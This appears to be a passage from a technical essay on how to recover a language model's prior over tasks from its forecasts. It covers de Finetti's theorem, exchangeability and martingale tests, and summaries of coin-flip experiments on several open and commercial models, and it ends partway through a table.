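Task weights must sum to one over some list of tasks, so a prior is always relative to that list. Suppose that after the example 2 → 4, a model completes 3 → with 6 (doubling) 40% of the time, 9 (squaring) 10% of the time and 5 (adding two) 50% of the time. All three rules fit the example perfectly, so these figures are also the prior weights, provided the model gives no weight to other rules. An auditor who lists only doubling and squaring will report 0.8 and 0.2. The ratio of 4 to 1 is correct, but the reported weights don't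 show that the rule with the most weight is missing.

The ratio stays correct here because each rule gives a different answer. When the missing task's predictions overlap with those of the listed tasks, the recovered weights are wrong. For example, suppose a model's prior is 90% fair coins and 10% two-headed coins, but an auditor lists a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The model's first forecast of heads is 0.55, which implies a prior weight of 0.17 on the biased coin. After three heads the forecast is 0.74, which implies a prior weight of 0.47. After ten heads the forecast is 0.996, which no mix of the two listed coins can produce. A recovered prior that changes with the contexts used to estimate it is therefore a sign that the list is wrong.

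A list can also be too fine. "Doubling" and "adding the number to itself" give the same output for every input, so behaviour can reveal only their combined weight.

The wording matters because even "I flipped a coin and it landed on" is evidence about what kind of text the model is completing. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, suggest that a language model may maintain a hierarchy of tasks, with "continue a series of independent draws" and "act in a dialogue" as alternatives near the top. On that view, an auditor always recovers the task weights that remain after the wording has ruled some alternatives in or out.

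In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked small open-weight models for a coin flip in 50 different wordings, and every model favoured heads. The researchers computed the probability of each answer from the model's token probabilities and rescaled the two to sum to one, which discards any other answer, such as the coin landing on its edge. The result also depends on how the probabilities are rescaled. If a model gives "heads" a probability of 0.03 and "tails" 0.01, dividing by the total gives heads 0.75. Gupta and colleagues point out that earlier work exponentiated the probabilities first, which would give heads 0.505 here and make a strong preference look like indifference.

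Post-training can also change the result, so an audit applies to only one version of a model. When a prompt stated that the coin landed on heads X% of the time, base models mostly ignored it and still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%, while the post-trained versions did somewhat better. Gupta and colleagues also fitted a discount factor γ, which multiplies the accumulated evidence before each new flip and equals 1 for ordinary Bayesian updating. Post-training moved γ in different directions, lowering it from 0.88 to 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B and raising it from 0.69 to 0.91 for Mistral-7B.

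### What one forecast leaves open

Four forecasters with very different priors all start by giving heads a probability of 0.5.

| Prior over the coin's bias | No flips | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Concentrated near fair, Beta(10, 10) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Always heads or always tails, equally likely | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
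| Bias of 0.211 or 0.789, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The first forecast equals the mean of the prior and carries no information about its spread. The 50 wordings that Gupta and colleagues used therefore show that the models favour heads, but not how many tails would change this. Falck and colleagues note that whole sequences identify the distribution over a coin's bias, but one-step forecasts do not.

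### De Finetti's theorem and the moments of the prior

Sequence probabilities are enough to identify the prior because of a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability to every finite sequence of heads and tails, and this probability depends only on how many of each there are, not on their order. Such forecasts are called exchangeable. De Finetti proved that the forecaster then behaves exactly like a Bayesian who believes that someone drew a coin from a particular prior and flipped it repeatedly, and only one prior fits its forecasts.

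The forecaster need not involve coins. *The infinite extendibility problem for exchangeable real-valued random vectors* (Mai, 2019) works through the example of Pólya's urn, which starts with r red and b blue balls. After each draw, the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. The colours follow the same probabilities as flips of a coin whose bias came from Beta(r, b), even though nobody chose a hidden bias for the urn.

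The prior is the distribution of long-run frequencies. If the forecaster generates many long sequences, a histogram of the fraction of heads in each approximates its prior. According to *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem* (2021), using the histogram from sequences of length n as the prior approximates the forecaster's probabilities for any fixed number of flips, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as √((log n)/n).

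The forecasts have to stay exchangeable at every length. A forecaster that is certain two flips will give one head and one tail, with both orders equally likely, is exchangeable over two flips, but no prior over coins produces its forecasts. More generally, Mai shows that if the first flip is heads with probability 1/2, the probability of two heads must be at least 1/4. A forecaster that lowers its probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.4 after one head, as in the gambler's fallacy, gives two heads a probability of 0.2, so no prior can explain its forecasts. Falck and colleagues apply the theorem to in-context learning, where the items are the examples in a prompt. Models' forecasts can depend on the order of the examples, so the auditor has to test for this before relying on the theorem.

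An audit uses sequences of limited length, and these determine only part of the prior. Let m(j) be the prior's jth moment, which is the average of θʲ over the possible biases θ. A coin with bias θ gives j heads in a row with probability θʲ, so m(j) is simply the forecaster's probability of j heads in a row. Any other sequence, with h heads and t tails, has the probability

average of θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ.

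Multiplying out the brackets leaves only powers of θ up to h + t. For example, the probability of a head followed by a tail is m(1) − m(2). Forecasts along sequences of length k and the first k moments therefore determine each other, so two priors with the same first k moments are indistinguishable over k flips.

The first and last rows of the table are such a pair. The uniform prior has moments 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The prior on two coins with biases of 0.211 and 0.789 has the same first three moments, so both priors give the same forecasts for the first three flips, whatever the results. Their fourth moments are 0.200 and 0.194, so their forecasts can differ from the fourth flip onward. After ten heads in a row, the forecast probabilities of another head are 0.92 and 0.79. The full set of moments determines the prior, because polynomials can approximate any continuous function on the interval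 from 0 to 1. *A nonstandard proof of de Finetti's theorem* (2019) uses this argument to prove uniqueness.

Assuming a fixed list of tasks reduces the number of unknowns. If the only possible biases are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, two moments determine all three weights, and a model whose forecast of heads moves from 0.50 to 0.62 after one head must weight the coins equally. But if the list is wrong, the auditor can still get precise weights and can't detect the error from the two forecasts. For example, a model with a uniform prior over all biases from 0 to 1 moves from 0.50 to 0.67, and the same calculation gives weights of 0.46, 0.07 and 0.46.

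### Prior strength and evidence weight

More forecasts do not always help. Suppose a learner has the prior Beta(a, b) but counts each observation as only a fraction w of an observation, by raising its likelihood to the power w. After h heads and t tails, its posterior density is proportional to

θ^(a + wh − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b + wt − 1),

which is Beta(a + wh, b + wt). Its forecast of heads is

(a + wh)/(a + b + wh + wt) = (a/w + h)/(a/w + b/w + h + t),

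where the second form comes from dividing top and bottom by w. This is exactly the forecast of a learner with prior Beta(a/w, b/w) that gives every observation full weight. The two agree after every possible sequence, so no number of these forecasts can tell them apart.

For instance, a learner with a uniform prior that gives each flip half weight makes the same forecasts as one with a Beta(2, 2) prior that gives each flip full weight. After two heads, both forecast heads with probability 2/3. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) interprets a + b as a prior sample size, the number of imaginary flips the prior counts as. The forecasts determine the ratio of a to b and the prior sample size divided by the weight w, but not the sample size itself.

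An auditor who only wants to predict more forecasts of the same kind can ignore the ambiguity and set w to 1 by convention. The ambiguity matters when the auditor wants to compare the prior with the training data. If a network trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases forecasts 2/3 after two heads, it may have inherited a prior that is too narrow, or inherited the correct prior and given the flips too little weight.

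Coherence tests don't resolve this either, since the underweighting learner makes the same forecasts as a true Bayesian. Discounting old evidence, by contrast, makes forecasts depend on the order of the flips. The rule that Gupta and colleagues fitted multiplies the current a and b by γ, then adds 1 to one of them for the new flip. With γ = 0.5 and a uniform prior, the forecast for heads is 0.375 after heads then tails, and 0.625 after tails then heads. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) raises the whole posterior to the power γ before each update. With γ = 0.5, this turns Beta(5, 5) into Beta(3, 3), whereas the first rule gives Beta(2.5, 2.5), so the two versions of γ are not interchangeable.

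One way to separate prior strength from evidence weight is to train the learner on a known mixture and assume that it inherited the mixture as its prior, which leaves w as the only unknown. Another is to use tasks with known likelihoods. With a fair and a two-headed coin, a forecast f implies a weight of 2f − 1 on the two-headed coin, so the auditor can calculate the log odds on that coin after each head:

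log odds after h heads = prior log odds + w × h × log 2.

Plotted against h, this is a straight line whose starting point gives the prior and whose slope gives w. With prior odds of 1:9 and half weight, four heads bring the odds to 4:9. A full-weight Bayesian would have had to start from 1:36 to reach the same odds, and the first forecast rules that out. In the Beta case, w can't be separated from the prior in this way, because a different prior in the family can offset any change in w.

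### How studies of people separate prior from evidence

Psychologists have long faced the same problem. In many experiments people revise their opinions in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern known as conservatism. As Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, observes, this pattern does not show whether people overweight the prior or underweight the evidence. A standard tool is a generalisation of Bayes' rule that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980, with separate weights on the two terms:

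log posterior odds = α × log prior odds + w × log likelihood ratio.

To estimate both weights, experimenters have to change the prior and the evidence independently and by known amounts. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), an experiment on how narratives affect beliefs, used informative clues with known odds. A Bayesian subject's log odds would have moved by 0.4055, the natural logarithm of 1.5, for each clue by which one side led, so a smaller slope would have indicated conservatism. The estimates rejected Bayesian updating.

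The weights also need a careful definition. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) applies one weight to the prior and another to a posterior that already contains the prior. Setting both weights to one therefore counts the prior twice, even though it looks like the Bayesian case.

A model's answers also may not match its posterior. Suppose the log odds of the answers start at log(1/3) and rise half as fast as the evidence warrants. The model may have prior odds of 1:3 and underweight the evidence, or it may have prior odds of 1:9, update correctly, and then halve all its log odds when it answers, as happens when sampling from two answers at a temperature of 2. To distinguish these cases, the auditor can read the token probabilities, or shift the prior by a known amount and check whether the log odds of the answers move by the full amount or by half.

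People show such distortions too. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* describes an experiment that showed subjects both the prior and the reliability of each cue, so they did not have to learn or remember either. In the best-fitting model, subjects still used the wrong likelihood parameters and a noisy version of the prior, lapsed occasionally, and chose according to a power of the posterior. A learner may not use a prior it has been told, as with the base models that ignored a coin's stated bias.

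In perception the experimenter cannot set the likelihood, because it depends on noise inside the observer. Researchers usually infer priors from the bias and variability of perceptual reports. If a person's prior and sensory noise are both bell curves, the average estimate depends only on the ratio of their widths, much as coin forecasts depend only on a/w and b/w. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) reports that inferring both widths gave strongly correlated estimates, and that fixing one width at its true value made the estimate of the other much more accurate. An experimenter can do the equivalent by measuring the sensory noise separately beforehand. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* instead fits one family of observer models to five types of task.

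The most general results come from Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*. They consider an observer with three unknown parts: a prior, an encoding that sets how precisely the observer senses each stimulus, and a loss function that sets how costly errors of different sizes are. When noise is low and the same on every trial, the responses identify the encoding, but the prior and the loss function are confounded. A different loss function fits equally well if the prior changes to compensate, except when the observer senses all stimuli with equal precision. (Goals raise a similar problem, since an agent's behaviour may not separate what it wants from how well it pursues it.)

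Varying the noise usually removes the confound, because different combinations of prior and loss predict different changes in bias as noise increases. Hahn and colleagues tested this on data from people who reproduced the orientation of a pattern shown for between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds. With 2,000 trials at a single duration, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst loss functions generally differed by less than 5, but when the same number of trials was split between two durations, the difference could exceed 20. In simulations, using four noise levels instead of one helped more than doubling the number of trials did.

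They also found exceptions. For estimates of quantities such as time intervals, researchers often assume that errors grow in proportion to the quantity and that the prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Under this model, the prior can't be separated from the loss function, however many noise levels are used. In a simulation, the two could be separated by exposing observers to a new distribution of intervals, which changed their prior.

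The theorems cover continuous one-dimensional quantities, not lists of discrete tasks, but the design is easy to copy with a language model because an auditor can vary the number and clarity of the examples with little effort. Shavit warns that the response format can hide an effect. When people judge how well a cue predicts an outcome, how common the cue is can affect a numerical rating, but it cancels out in a choice between two outcomes of the same cue. Similarly, any factor that multiplies both answers to a prompt cancels out in their ratio, so an auditor who records only ratios cannot recover that factor.

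### Why a good Bayesian fit proves little

All these designs assume that the experimenter knows how the learner interprets the evidence. Without that assumption, Bayes' rule excludes very little. Shmaya and Yariv (2016) show in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* that if subjects may hold any view of how the experiment works, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) shows that a Bayesian account exists when the prior is an average of the possible posteriors, with positive weight on each. Suppose someone starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.6 after one message and 0.3 after the other. They are Bayesian if they expected the first message two thirds of the time, since 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.5. Bayes' rule would exclude only patterns such as moving upwards after both messages.

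Gupta and colleagues' discount factors can be reinterpreted in this way. They fitted γ to sequences in which the probability of heads changed from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 flips. A Bayesian who expected coins to change would also give old flips less weight, so a γ below 1 does not by itself show faulty updating, though it does rule out a Bayesian who assumes a single fixed coin.

The complete class theorem, a classical result in decision theory, supports a similar conclusion based on performance. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Under mild conditions, every admissible rule is the best rule for some prior, or a limit of such rules. A graph shows why for two tasks. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its average losses on the two tasks. Choosing at random between two rules gives the points on the line segment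 between them, so the achievable points form a convex region. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge of this region, and a straight line can be drawn through it with the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives a non-negative weight for each task. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are a prior under which no other rule has a lower average loss.

Any learner that performs sensibly will therefore look Bayesian if the auditor can choose the prior after seeing its predictions. Even a forecaster that always outputs 0.5 looks Bayesian under a prior that puts all its weight on a fair coin.

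The theorem also applies to one decision problem at a time, so the prior it supplies can change with the length of the context. For example, the rule that estimates a coin's bias from h heads in n flips as (h + √n/2)/(n + √n) minimises the worst-case squared error. It is the Bayesian estimate under Beta(1, 1) for 4 flips, Beta(2, 2) for 16 and Beta(5, 5) for 100. An auditor who tested only 16-flip contexts would find a perfect fit to Beta(2, 2) and miss that the learner has no single prior. To detect this, the auditor has to fit the prior at one length and check its forecasts at others.

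## Checking whether the model updates coherently

Before quoting a prior, an auditor should test whether any single prior could have produced the model's forecasts. The simplest test is to reorder the examples, which would not change forecasts based on a prior over coins. The learner that starts from a uniform prior and halves the weight of old flips fails this test, since its forecast of heads is 0.375 after heads-tails and 0.625 after tails-heads. If an auditor assumes that the prior is worth two imaginary flips and solves for its mean, the first order gives 0.25 and the second gives 0.75, although the learner started from 0.5. No prior over independent flips fits both forecasts, so the estimated mean depends on an order that the auditor may have chosen arbitrarily.

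### Two properties of a coherent forecaster

Exchangeability, the indifference to order that de Finetti's theorem requires, means that for every length ℓ and every reordering σ of the positions,

p(z₁, …, z_ℓ) = p(z_σ(1), …, z_σ(ℓ)).

An auditor who can read token probabilities can test this on short sequences without sampling. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.5 at first, 0.7 after one head and 0.4 after one tail. Heads-tails then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and tails-heads has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The model fails the test because these probabilities differ.

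The martingale property is a weaker requirement. It holds if, for every n and k,

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ).

The forecast for the next item must equal the forecast for an item k steps ahead. The auditor computes the second forecast by having the model generate the items in between and averaging its forecasts over many such continuations. For example, a forecaster with a uniform prior over a coin's bias gives heads a probability of 2/3 after seeing one head. If it then generates a flip itself, its forecast rises to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and falls to 1/2 with probability 1/3, so the average is still 2/3. The generated flip contains no new information about the coin, so it shouldn't change the forecast on average. Falck and colleagues call a systematic change an "introspective hallucination".

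Every exchangeable forecaster has the martingale property, because swapping items n + 1 and n + k leaves all probabilities unchanged. But a forecaster can have the martingale property without being exchangeable. For example, the learner that halves old evidence forecasts heads at 0.75 after one head. If the next flip is sampled from this forecast, the forecast becomes 0.875 with probability 0.75 or 0.375 with probability 0.25, which averages 0.75. The learner satisfies the martingale property at every step, but its forecasts depend on the order of the flips, so an auditor needs to test both properties.

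Failing the order test excludes only priors over independent draws. As Aswadi and colleagues point out, a prior can also range over Markov chains, in which each item depends on the one before. A forecaster with such a prior can treat heads-heads-tails-tails and heads-tails-heads-tails differently, because the first contains a repeated head and the second doesn't. It must still give equal probability to any two sequences that start with the same item and contain the same transitions, such as heads-heads-tails-heads and heads-tails-heads-heads. If every item keeps recurring, this condition also guarantees that such a prior exists.

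### Three checks on generated sequences

Falck and colleagues turned these ideas into three statistics. In each run, they gave a model n observed items and had it generate m more. They repeated this to get 200 continuations for the coin and Gaussian data.

The first check tests for drift by subtracting the mean of the second half of each continuation from the mean of the first half, then averaging the differences. If the martingale property holds, the expected result is zero.

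The second check compares correlations at different distances. With heads coded as 1 and tails as 0, it averages

zᵢ × (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ).

When a Bayesian generates flips, each one counts as evidence about the coin, so the flips are correlated. But neighbouring flips are no more correlated than distant ones, so the average should be zero. It is positive for a model that tends to repeat its last flip and negative for one that tends to alternate.

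The third check tests whether the model's uncertainty shrinks correctly as it sees more flips. The fraction of heads differs from one continuation to the next, and the spread of these fractions measures the model's uncertainty about the coin's bias. For an ordinary Bayesian, the spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many observed flips should halve it, provided that the continuations lengthen in step with the observed data. This check can catch the learner that halves old evidence, because its uncertainty stops shrinking once the early flips have almost no weight.

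The data came from three sources: coins with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7; bell curves with means of −1, 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1; and invented patient records. Half of the patients had a fever, and a disease affected 70% of those with a fever and 30% of the rest. The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Every prompt stated that the data were independent and identically distributed, so a model that treated the order as informative contradicted its instructions.

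For the first two checks, Falck and colleagues compared each model with simulations of an exact Bayesian forecaster and counted a result outside the simulated 95% interval as a failure. The forecaster's prior had almost no effect on these intervals. With 50 observed flips, the intervals from a uniform prior and a Beta(1, 11) prior, which strongly favours tails, differed by about 0.0001. An auditor can therefore run these checks without knowing the model's prior.

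| Data | Observed | Generated | Result of the first two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 50 | 25 | Most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| Coin | 50 | 100 | Failures were more frequent |
| Coin | 100 | 1,000 | Llama 2 and Mistral, the only models tested, failed more severely |
| Bell curve with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |

In the runs with 1,000 generated flips, the forecasts drifted steadily towards heads. GPT-3.5 passed the bell-curve test shown in the table, but its generated values had a variance of 0.71 when the prompt had stated a variance of 1. Uncertainty about the mean can only raise the variance above 1, so no prior over the mean explains the result. On the patient records, both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, deviated from the Bayesian reference.

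Uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. An unusual prior is unlikely to explain GPT-3.5's behavior. Only a strong prior near the true bias would explain its narrow spread after few flips, but that prior would also keep the spread narrow after many flips, when GPT-3.5's was too wide.

Short and long coin sequences gave different results partly because the longer test has more statistical power. For a fair coin and 200 continuations, the 95% interval for drift is roughly ±0.03 with 25 generated flips and ±0.014 with 100, so a drift of 0.02 would pass the short test and fail the long one. Falck and colleagues also reshuffled the observed flips before each continuation in the first two checks, so a pass doesn't show that a model ignores the order of the examples in its prompt. All their runs began with at least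 20 observed items, by which point the prior has lost most of its influence. An auditor who wants to recover a prior needs coherent forecasts after zero to five examples, and these experiments did not test that range.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models with instruction tuning (a common form of post-training), generally did worst. This suggests that post-training can damage coherence, although the models differed in other ways too. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 coin sequences improved its results, but the model still failed some checks.

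### Tests on newer models

Later studies changed both the tests and the models, and none of the four below repeats the coin and bell-curve checks on a leading model of 2026. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to the original design in *From Drift to Coherence*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous output, and read the exact probability of each option at every step. In their example with Llama, the average forecast drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. It drifted much less when the prompt began with five "seed" answers that the model had given to the plain question in separate runs.

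Kim and colleagues interpret the settled forecast as the model's true belief, but their accuracy figures make this doubtful. On the CommonsenseQA benchmark, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% when the researchers used its repeated answers without seeds. With five seeds, accuracy returned to 78%. The repetition itself had apparently changed what the forecasts settled on. A settled average is also necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property, as the paper acknowledges. The early drift matters most for an audit because it occurs where the prior has the most influence.

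*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on sequences of 100 coin flips. Small models often stayed too close to 0.5, and larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Overshooting alone does not prove incoherence, because a Bayesian who considered only biases of 0.1 and 0.9 would also settle on 0.1 when flipping a coin with a bias of 0.25. A more serious problem for explaining the forecasts with a prior over coins is that they differed depending on whether the same flips arrived in one prompt or one at a time in a conversation. This difference was largest in the smaller models.

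In *Martingale Score* (2025), He, Shirado and colleagues applied the martingale idea to written reasoning. They used a second model to rate how strongly a model believed a claim at the start and end of its reasoning, and regressed the change on the starting belief. The slope should be zero, because a coherent reasoner can't predict the direction of its own updates. Across GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama models, beliefs commonly moved further in the direction they already leaned. This result is easiest to interpret when the model generates everything between the two ratings. If evidence arrives from outside, a coherent but underconfident forecaster gives the same result. Someone who assigns 60% to events that happen 80% of the time will usually move upwards as evidence arrives.

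In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), which covers the newest models, Filbry, Melo and Gal asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 and the older Qwen 2.5 for probabilities of related future events. They then looked for a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair by the model's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. For example, a model that gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns at most 1. When each question had its own chat, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

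The forecasts in an audit usually come from separate prompts, so the higher failure rate is the relevant one. Some of these failures may be noise, since stated probabilities vary between runs and two of them will rarely sum to exactly one. Using token probabilities instead would avoid this noise.

Filbry and colleagues also gave five models a prior over eight invented protein classes, the likelihoods and the results of up to six experiments, and asked for the posterior. All five were far off when they had to answer immediately, but the three that could reason came close to the exact result when allowed to do so first. This shows that current models can apply Bayes' rule to a prior in the prompt. It reveals little about the prior they inherited from training, because the prompt replaced it. An auditor who turns on reasoning to pass a coherence test may therefore measure this calculation instead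 of the model's inherited prior.

### Order effects as extra log loss

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable. They argue that the useful question is how much the violations cost in prediction. Let b be the Bayesian forecast, q_g the model's forecast with the examples in order g, and q̄ the average of the model's forecasts over orders. Then

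average over g of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J.

The left-hand side is the extra log loss from using one random order. On the right, the first term is the extra loss that remains after averaging over orders, and J is the extra loss caused by order dependence. J is never negative and is zero when every order gives the same forecast.

After one head and one tail, the learner that halves old evidence forecasts 0.375 or 0.625, depending on the order, while the Bayesian forecast is 0.5. The learner's two forecasts average 0.5, so the first term is zero and J is 0.047 bits. The best possible loss on this flip is 1 bit, so the order effect adds about 5%.

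In the experiments by Chlon and colleagues, the total excess loss was small on simple data. After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's loss was 0.020 bits per prediction higher than a Bayesian forecaster's, and the 14B version's was 0.011 higher, after mixing each forecast with 1% of a uniform one. On 1,200 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, each with eight examples, averaging over 16 orders reduced the log loss by only 0.0023 and had no clear effect on accuracy. The excess loss was larger when models answered questions from a set of retrieved passages, where averaging over passage orders reduced it by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and by about a tenth of that for Llama-3.1-8B.

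They also traced part of the order effect to positional encoding, which represents each token's place in the text. Without changing the weights or the text, they renumbered the positions in Qwen2.5-7B so that every example started at the same position number. The variance of its forecasts across orders fell by a factor of 21, from 0.0051 to 0.00024. Its forecasts did not improve, however, as log loss rose slightly from 0.616 to 0.636.

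A second experiment used small transformers trained on coin flips, with and without positional encoding. Without it, the variance across orders was zero to within rounding error, as the design guaranteed. With four common encodings, the variance was between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, thousands of times smaller than in Qwen. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ, but it suggests that positional encoding makes order effects possible, but training largely determines their size. Qwen was trained on ordinary text, in which order usually matters.

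Chlon and colleagues argue convincingly that a Bayesian model can predict a language model's behaviour despite order effects, but they concede the objection that matters for recovering a prior. The 0.047 bits in the coin example look negligible, yet the two orders imply prior means of 0.25 and 0.75. Log loss grows with the square of a small forecast error, while the error in the recovered prior grows in proportion to the forecast error and also increases with context length.

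The variance of 0.0051 in Qwen's forecasts on prompts with 16 examples is a standard deviation of about 0.07. Suppose an auditor sees a forecast after eight heads in 16 flips and again assumes a prior worth two imaginary flips. The forecast is then (a + 8)/18, where a/2 is the prior mean, so an error of 0.07 in the forecast shifts the implied prior mean by about 0.64. This is enough to move it from 0.5 to an impossible value below 0 or above 1.

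A small log loss is also weak evidence of which prior a model has. After 256 flips, the uniform prior and Beta(½, ½), which favours extreme biases, give forecasts that differ by less than 0.002. When Chlon and colleagues compared the order-averaged Qwen models with both priors, the fits differed by 0.013 to 0.017 bits after four flips and by at most 0.004 bits after 16.

### After a failed check

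One option is to average over orders. With three examples, an auditor can use all six orders. Eight examples have 40,320 orders, but averaging over a random sample of 16 reduces a standard deviation of 0.07 to a standard error of about 0.018. Averaging makes sense only if order is irrelevant to the task. In another test by Chlon and colleagues, the first example carried special meaning, and removing the position signal raised the log loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

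The averaged forecasts may still not match any prior. A model that forecasts heads at 0.5 initially, 0.7 after one head and 0.4 after one tail gives heads-tails and tails-heads different probabilities. Averaging over orders can't fix this, because a context of one flip has only one order. The auditor should repeat the coherence tests on the averaged forecasts at several context lengths. If they pass, the recovered prior describes the averaged forecaster, but a user who sends a prompt in a single order may get a noticeably different answer.

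Shorter sequences are another option, since drift accumulates as a model conditions on its own output. But Kim and colleagues found early drift, so short sequences can still drift. Their other remedy, fine-tuning the model to reduce drift, is unsuitable for an audit because it changes the model under study. An auditor with access to token probabilities may not need generated sequences at all.

*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) instead describes a method that encourages generation to be insensitive to order and filters out non-Bayesian continuations. This may be reasonable when the aim is a usable estimate of uncertainty, but it is risky in an audit because filtering makes the remaining continuations look coherent even if the model is not.

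If the violations persist, the auditor can report a range. If the implied prior odds of doubling against squaring vary from 3:1 to 6:1 across orders and wordings, no single number is right, but the model still favours doubling. If they vary from 1:2 to 4:1, even the ranking depends on the prompt, and the auditor should stop speaking of one prior. A prior over Markov chains may still fit. But if the model also gives clearly different probabilities to heads-heads-tails-heads and heads-tails-heads-heads, no such prior fits either, and the auditor can report only the forecasts themselves, with the order and wording that produced them.

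## Reading the prior from forecasts made with little evidence

A prior influences a forecast most when the prompt contains no examples, so the easiest ways to estimate it are to observe what the model does with almost no evidence. An auditor can read the probabilities the model assigns to answers when the prompt has no examples, ask the model to state a distribution, or have it generate long sequences from an empty prompt and record the long-run frequencies of the outcomes.

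These procedures estimate different things. Suppose a model has a uniform prior over a coin's bias. Its answer probabilities give only the prior's mean, 0.5. Its stated distribution is a self-report, which would be Beta(1, 1) if accurate. The generated sequences could show the whole prior, because their long-run fractions of heads would be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

### Coin flips without examples

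Gupta and colleagues read answer probabilities for 50 wordings of a coin flip and found that every model favoured heads. The preference persisted even when the prompt stated the coin's bias. Base models stayed at roughly 60–80% heads, so they were off by 40 to 60 percentage points when the stated chance of heads was 20%. Post-trained models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated bias was close to 0% or 100%. With dice, however, base models were generally more accurate. Size made little difference in the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

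Examples worked better than statements. Three flips in the prompt considerably reduced Llama-3.1-8B's error, but 100 flips did not remove it. A prior over the coin's bias does not easily explain both results. A weak prior that favours heads, such as Beta(1.4, 0.6), starts at 0.70 and falls to 0.504 after 50 heads in 100 flips, which leaves almost no error. Beta(70, 30) also starts at 0.70 and is still at 0.60 after the same 100 flips, but three flips would barely move it.

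### A discount on older flips

Gupta and colleagues describe the updates with their discount factor γ, which shrinks both parameters of Beta(a, b) before each new flip is counted. The table shows how a learner with a uniform prior and γ = 0.9 updates through three heads and three tails.

| Flip | a | b | Forecast of heads | Forecast without a discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
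| Heads | 1.90 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Heads | 2.71 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Heads | 3.44 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Tails | 3.10 | 1.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Tails | 2.79 | 2.49 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Tails | 2.51 | 3.24 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

If the tails come first, the final forecast is 0.56 instead of 0.44, whereas an undiscounted learner gives 0.5 for both orders.

A discount of 0.9 is mild for these models, whose fitted values ranged from 0.31 for the post-trained Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the post-trained Mistral-7B. After three flips, the starting values of a and b keep 73% of their weight if γ is 0.9, but only 3% if γ is 0.31. For a model like Gemma, an auditor has to measure the prior with no examples or one, because almost none of it remains after that.

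The discount may also explain part of the error that remained after 100 flips. Even a perfect Bayesian's forecast for a fair coin would be off by about 0.04 on average at that point, because the flips vary by chance. With γ = 0.88, the value for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the average error would be about 0.10, and more flips would not reduce it, because only recent ones count. Gupta and colleagues attribute most deviations to poor priors rather than faulty updates, but this calculation suggests that the updates matter too. However, they fitted γ to sequences in which the coin's bias changed halfway, and the discount could be milder when the bias stays the same.

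### Wording, tokens and answer format

Averaging over 50 wordings gives a stable number but hides how much the wording matters. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025), the task was to produce a 0 or a 1 with a stated probability. The researchers used 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, described each distribution in four ways, and sampled 100 answers for each description. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability of a 1 and how often the model produced a 1.

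| Model | States chance of 1 | States chance of 0 | States both, 1 first | States both, 0 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.1 | 24.5 | 12.4 | 16.4 |
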